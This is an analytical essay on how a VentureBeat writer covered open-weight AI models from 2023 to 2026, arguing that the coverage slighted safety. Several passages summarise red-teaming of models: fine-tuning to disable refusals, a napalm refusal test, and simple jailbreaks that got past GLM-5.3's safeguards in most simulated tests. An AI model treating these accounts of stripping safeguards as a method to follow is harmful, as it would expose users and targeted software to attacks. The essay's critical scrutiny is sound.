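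Franzen's later articles may rely more on independent indexes such as Artificial Analysis's, but this is unconfirmed. With an index, he would not have to depend on the developer's chart, though the people who run an index also make choices that affect scores. In April 2025, for example, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 without any change to the model.

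## Competitive good or safety risk

Franzen and VentureBeat usually present open-weight models as good news for competition. They discuss safety mostly when a model's developer has announced something about it. The main exception is the Mixtral article of December 2023, which raised the subject because a business professor had posted about it.

### Free models and pressure on OpenAI

Franzen's September 2023 VentureBeat article on Llama 2 Long set the pattern. Meta's researchers had trained Llama 2 on another 400 billion tokens, including more long texts. They reported that the resulting model handled long prompts better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2. Franzen called this "a big validation" of Meta's approach and a sign that open source could compete with the "pay to play" models of well-funded startups. The result showed that Meta could train a good model, but it was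 little evidence of whether giving models away works. Meta was also far richer than either startup, so it was hardly an underdog.

In January 2024 someone posted an unreleased Mistral model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. VentureBeat focused mainly on what this meant for OpenAI, and predicted that a free model as good as GPT-4 would put "enormous competitive pressure" on its subscriptions. VentureBeat also found it hilarious that Mensch, instead of demanding a takedown, commented that the poster "might consider attribution".

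The article doesn't discuss what would have happened if the leaked model had been dangerous. Mistral had chosen to share it with a few customers, and one person at one of them permanently overrode that choice. The same could happen to a closed model that its developer was withholding for safety reasons. VentureBeat had some reason not to worry about this leak, since Mensch described the model as old and it apparently fell short of GPT-4, but the article doesn't make that argument. It also doesn't address whether a company could lawfully use the leaked file.

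By November 2025, Franzen was describing Kimi K2 Thinking, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as at least the equal of OpenAI's best. He wrote in VentureBeat that the gap between closed and open models had "effectively collapsed for high-end reasoning and coding". He relied on Moonshot's own scores, such as 60.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test, against 54.9% for GPT-5. He asked why companies would keep paying for closed models, and noted that Airbnb already relied heavily on another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen.

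In that article, Franzen treated the model's Chinese origin only as a source of price competition and did not discuss safety or security. He reported that the model could take 200 to 300 actions in a row, such as searching the web or running code, without human help. A company about to give such an agent access to its systems would also want to know how easily a malicious web page could redirect it.

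### Testing Mixtral with one question

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on X in December 2023 that Mixtral seemed to have "no safety guardrails". VentureBeat first presented this as an advantage for people who disliked OpenAI's content rules, because they now had a comparable model that would produce material other models refused to. It then said the lack of guardrails "may present a challenge to policymakers and regulators", but quoted none. When VentureBeat asked a version of the model on Hugging Face how to make napalm, the model refused, and VentureBeat concluded that this version "does contain guardrails".

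One refusal is weak evidence even about the version on the website. A model's output is partly random, so a model that complied with a request 95% of the time would still refuse it one time in twenty. VentureBeat also called the napalm prompt "common", so it was one of the prompts a developer or host was most likely to have blocked.

The test is even weaker evidence about the weights people had downloaded. The refusal could have come from a filter on the website or from a hidden instruction that the host put before every prompt, and neither would come with a download. It could also have come from training, which users can partly undo by fine-tuning. The website may even have been running a version tuned for conversation rather than the one Mistral had released the week before. Mistral had distributed that one as a torrent, which users copy directly from one another, so no website could control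 it. The refusal therefore doesn't contradict Mollick, though readers could easily have found it reassuring.

VentureBeat could have run a better test. Its article says Mixtral worked on some Apple desktop computers, so a reporter with one could have downloaded the model and asked it a range of dangerous questions in different wordings. Even this would have shown only how readily the model answered. Instructions for napalm are old and easy to find, so a model that supplies them adds little danger. It takes specialists to find out whether a model can give a criminal real help, and one at about the level of GPT-3.5 probably could not.

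### Safety in the developer's words

VentureBeat's article on the Llama 4 launch covers safety in one sentence. It lists four measures without assessing them: Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which screen for harmful text and for attempts to trick the model; CyberSecEval, a set of security tests; and an automated method of attacking the model to find weaknesses. The two screening tools help a company control its own chatbot, but anyone who wants harmful answers can leave them off. VentureBeat is more skeptical in the next paragraph, where it links Meta's claim of reduced political bias to Mark Zuckerberg's embrace of President Trump.

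The most detailed safety passage is in a VentureBeat article on two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced on August 5, 2025. The article spends about a tenth of its length on safety, and it is unconfirmed whether Franzen wrote it. OpenAI had removed some material on chemical, biological and nuclear threats from the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. To simulate an attacker, it then fine-tuned the larger model on sensitive biology and cybersecurity data, disabled its refusals and let it browse the web. OpenAI found that even this version stayed below the "High" risk level in its own safety framework.

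This experiment addresses the main worry about removable guardrails, which is how much harm a model can do without them. But OpenAI ran the experiment and defined "High", and it had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the models. VentureBeat reported that three independent expert groups had reviewed the conclusions, but quoted none of them. It also called the tests among the most sophisticated of their kind, without attributing the claim. An independent expert might have pointed out that released weights are permanent while fine-tuning methods improve, so an attacker could get further in 2027 than OpenAI did in 2025.

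The table shows which of the usual arguments about open weights appear in six VentureBeat articles, one each on Llama 2 Long, Mixtral, the Mistral leak, Llama 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Argument | Articles that make it | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models put competitive pressure on closed ones | All except Mixtral's, which only compares scores | Mostly the writer |
| A company can keep its data on its own computers | gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking | The writer |
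| Openness helps people inspect models or study their safety | gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenAI; the writer |
| A model may come without guardrails | Mixtral | Ethan Mollick |
| An attacker can train the guardrails away | gpt-oss, by implication | OpenAI |
| Nobody can recall a model after its release | None | |

The missing argument concerns the clearest difference between open and closed models. It would have fit into the leak article, which noted that the leaked files were still online. None of the six articles quotes a security researcher or a regulator. They mostly quote company executives, and Mollick is the only outsider quoted on risk.

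### Chinese models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, other outlets increasingly covered Chinese open-weight models as a security issue. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 made hacking cheaper, because it rivaled leading American models and cost roughly half as much to run. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had awed AI developers and alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington.

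Franzen also led with security when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. His headline, *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* (Franzen, 2026), also mentions a "serious vulnerability" the model reportedly found in Cursor, an AI coding company. According to an unsigned summary of VentureBeat's article, the model had progressed from finding flaws to combining them into working attacks. Z.ai was limiting access to sensitive functions and planned to publish the weights after safety evaluations.

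Other outlets gave the story similar emphasis. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing attacks. It also mentioned a recent automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. WIRED's report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), said the model could be "a gift" to companies looking for bugs in their own systems, but could cause problems if criminals used it.

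So Franzen does cover risk when it is newsworthy, but in this case Z.ai had itself publicized the risk. Its description of the model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and, in the next sentence, advertises a leading score for finding vulnerabilities, so the warning was also good publicity. When Franzen returned to the model the following week, he wrote about its price. His opening, reproduced in Techmeme's *Z.ai prices GLM-5.3 API access*, mentions the model's "stunning debut" and the flaw in Cursor.

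Z.ai's restrictions could only last until it published the weights of GLM-5.3, when anyone could run the model without applying for access. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that this would happen about two weeks after the launch. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The comparison also favors closed models to some extent, because Anthropic can monitor requests on its own servers, but Z.ai can't monitor those on other people's. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at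 hacking. It is unconfirmed whether Franzen reported either assessment.

On September 21, four days after the government published its assessment, Franzen (2026) focused again on rank and price in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. He introduced MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics and car maker Xiaomi, as the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. This time he led with an independent score instead of the developer's chart. He treated the model's Chinese origin as a practical matter, noting in a parenthesis that Xiaomi's own service is "trickier" for companies with restrictions on using servers in China. A company can avoid that problem by running the weights itself, but it would still have to check the model for political censorship or hidden flaws.

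The next day, The Decoder's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic had accused Xiaomi of "illegal distillation", or training its model on Claude's answers without permission. The accusation comes from a competitor and may have surfaced too late for Franzen's launch report, but a company choosing a model would want to know that a legal dispute might follow.

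Franzen therefore gave security more attention in August 2026 than in any of the 2023 articles, but his coverage of GLM-5.3's price and of MiMo doesn't suggest a lasting change. It is unconfirmed whether he has written about any proposal in Washington to ban Chinese models.

### Whether open models caught up

VentureBeat's January 2024 article on the leaked model said that the open source community was "catching up fast". It had little evidence for this, since the model had come close to GPT-4 on a test called EQ-Bench, and GPT-4 was already ten months old. The prediction was still a good one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in April 2026, and according to DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 also reached 60 in August, which suggests that open models were about four months behind.

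That estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page, which uses a later version of the index, ranks Xiaomi's model first among 114 large open-weight models with a score of only 46. If the index also became harder between April and August, GLM-5.3 was closer to the best closed models than it appears from the two scores of 60.

Judging by the dates in the Anthropic report, open models probably lag closed ones in hacking by at least four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues describe the two models as having similar kinds of ability but don't say that GLM-5.3 is as good, so the lag could be longer.

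Franzen's claim that the gap had "effectively collapsed" by November 2025 has held up less well. In April 2026, three leading Chinese open models still trailed GPT-5.5 by at least six points on Artificial Analysis's index. Open models had caught up with some closed models on some tests, but closed developers then released better models. Comparisons with public models can also understate the gap, since Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

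Those organizations used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lag that Franzen treats as a measure of competition is also the time defenders have to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A shorter lag gives a company that uses AI good free models sooner, but leaves its security staff less time to fix those flaws.

### What a business publication can leave out

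VentureBeat could reply that it deliberately covers cost and capability, and that readers who want a debate about misuse can find one elsewhere. This is a fair defense of the Llama 2 Long article. A manager reading about how a model handles long documents doesn't need a paragraph on biological weapons, especially when the model can't be downloaded.

This defense is weaker for the Kimi K2 Thinking article, which goes well beyond what a buyer needs. Franzen discusses OpenAI's commitments of more than $1.4 trillion for computing, a possible government guarantee for its loans, and critics' fear that an AI bubble could take down the world economy. He could also have included a sentence about safeguards.

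Some of the missing safety information is also about cost. A company that offers customers an open-weight chatbot may have to choose, install and maintain filters that a closed provider would include in its service. Price comparisons should include that expense, which could easily matter more to a small company than a difference of a few cents per million tokens. Criminals who download a capable model may also use it against VentureBeat's readers, as the reported flaw in Cursor suggests. Without taking a side on open weights, Franzen could have told these readers who had tested the safeguards and what protection a company would need to add.
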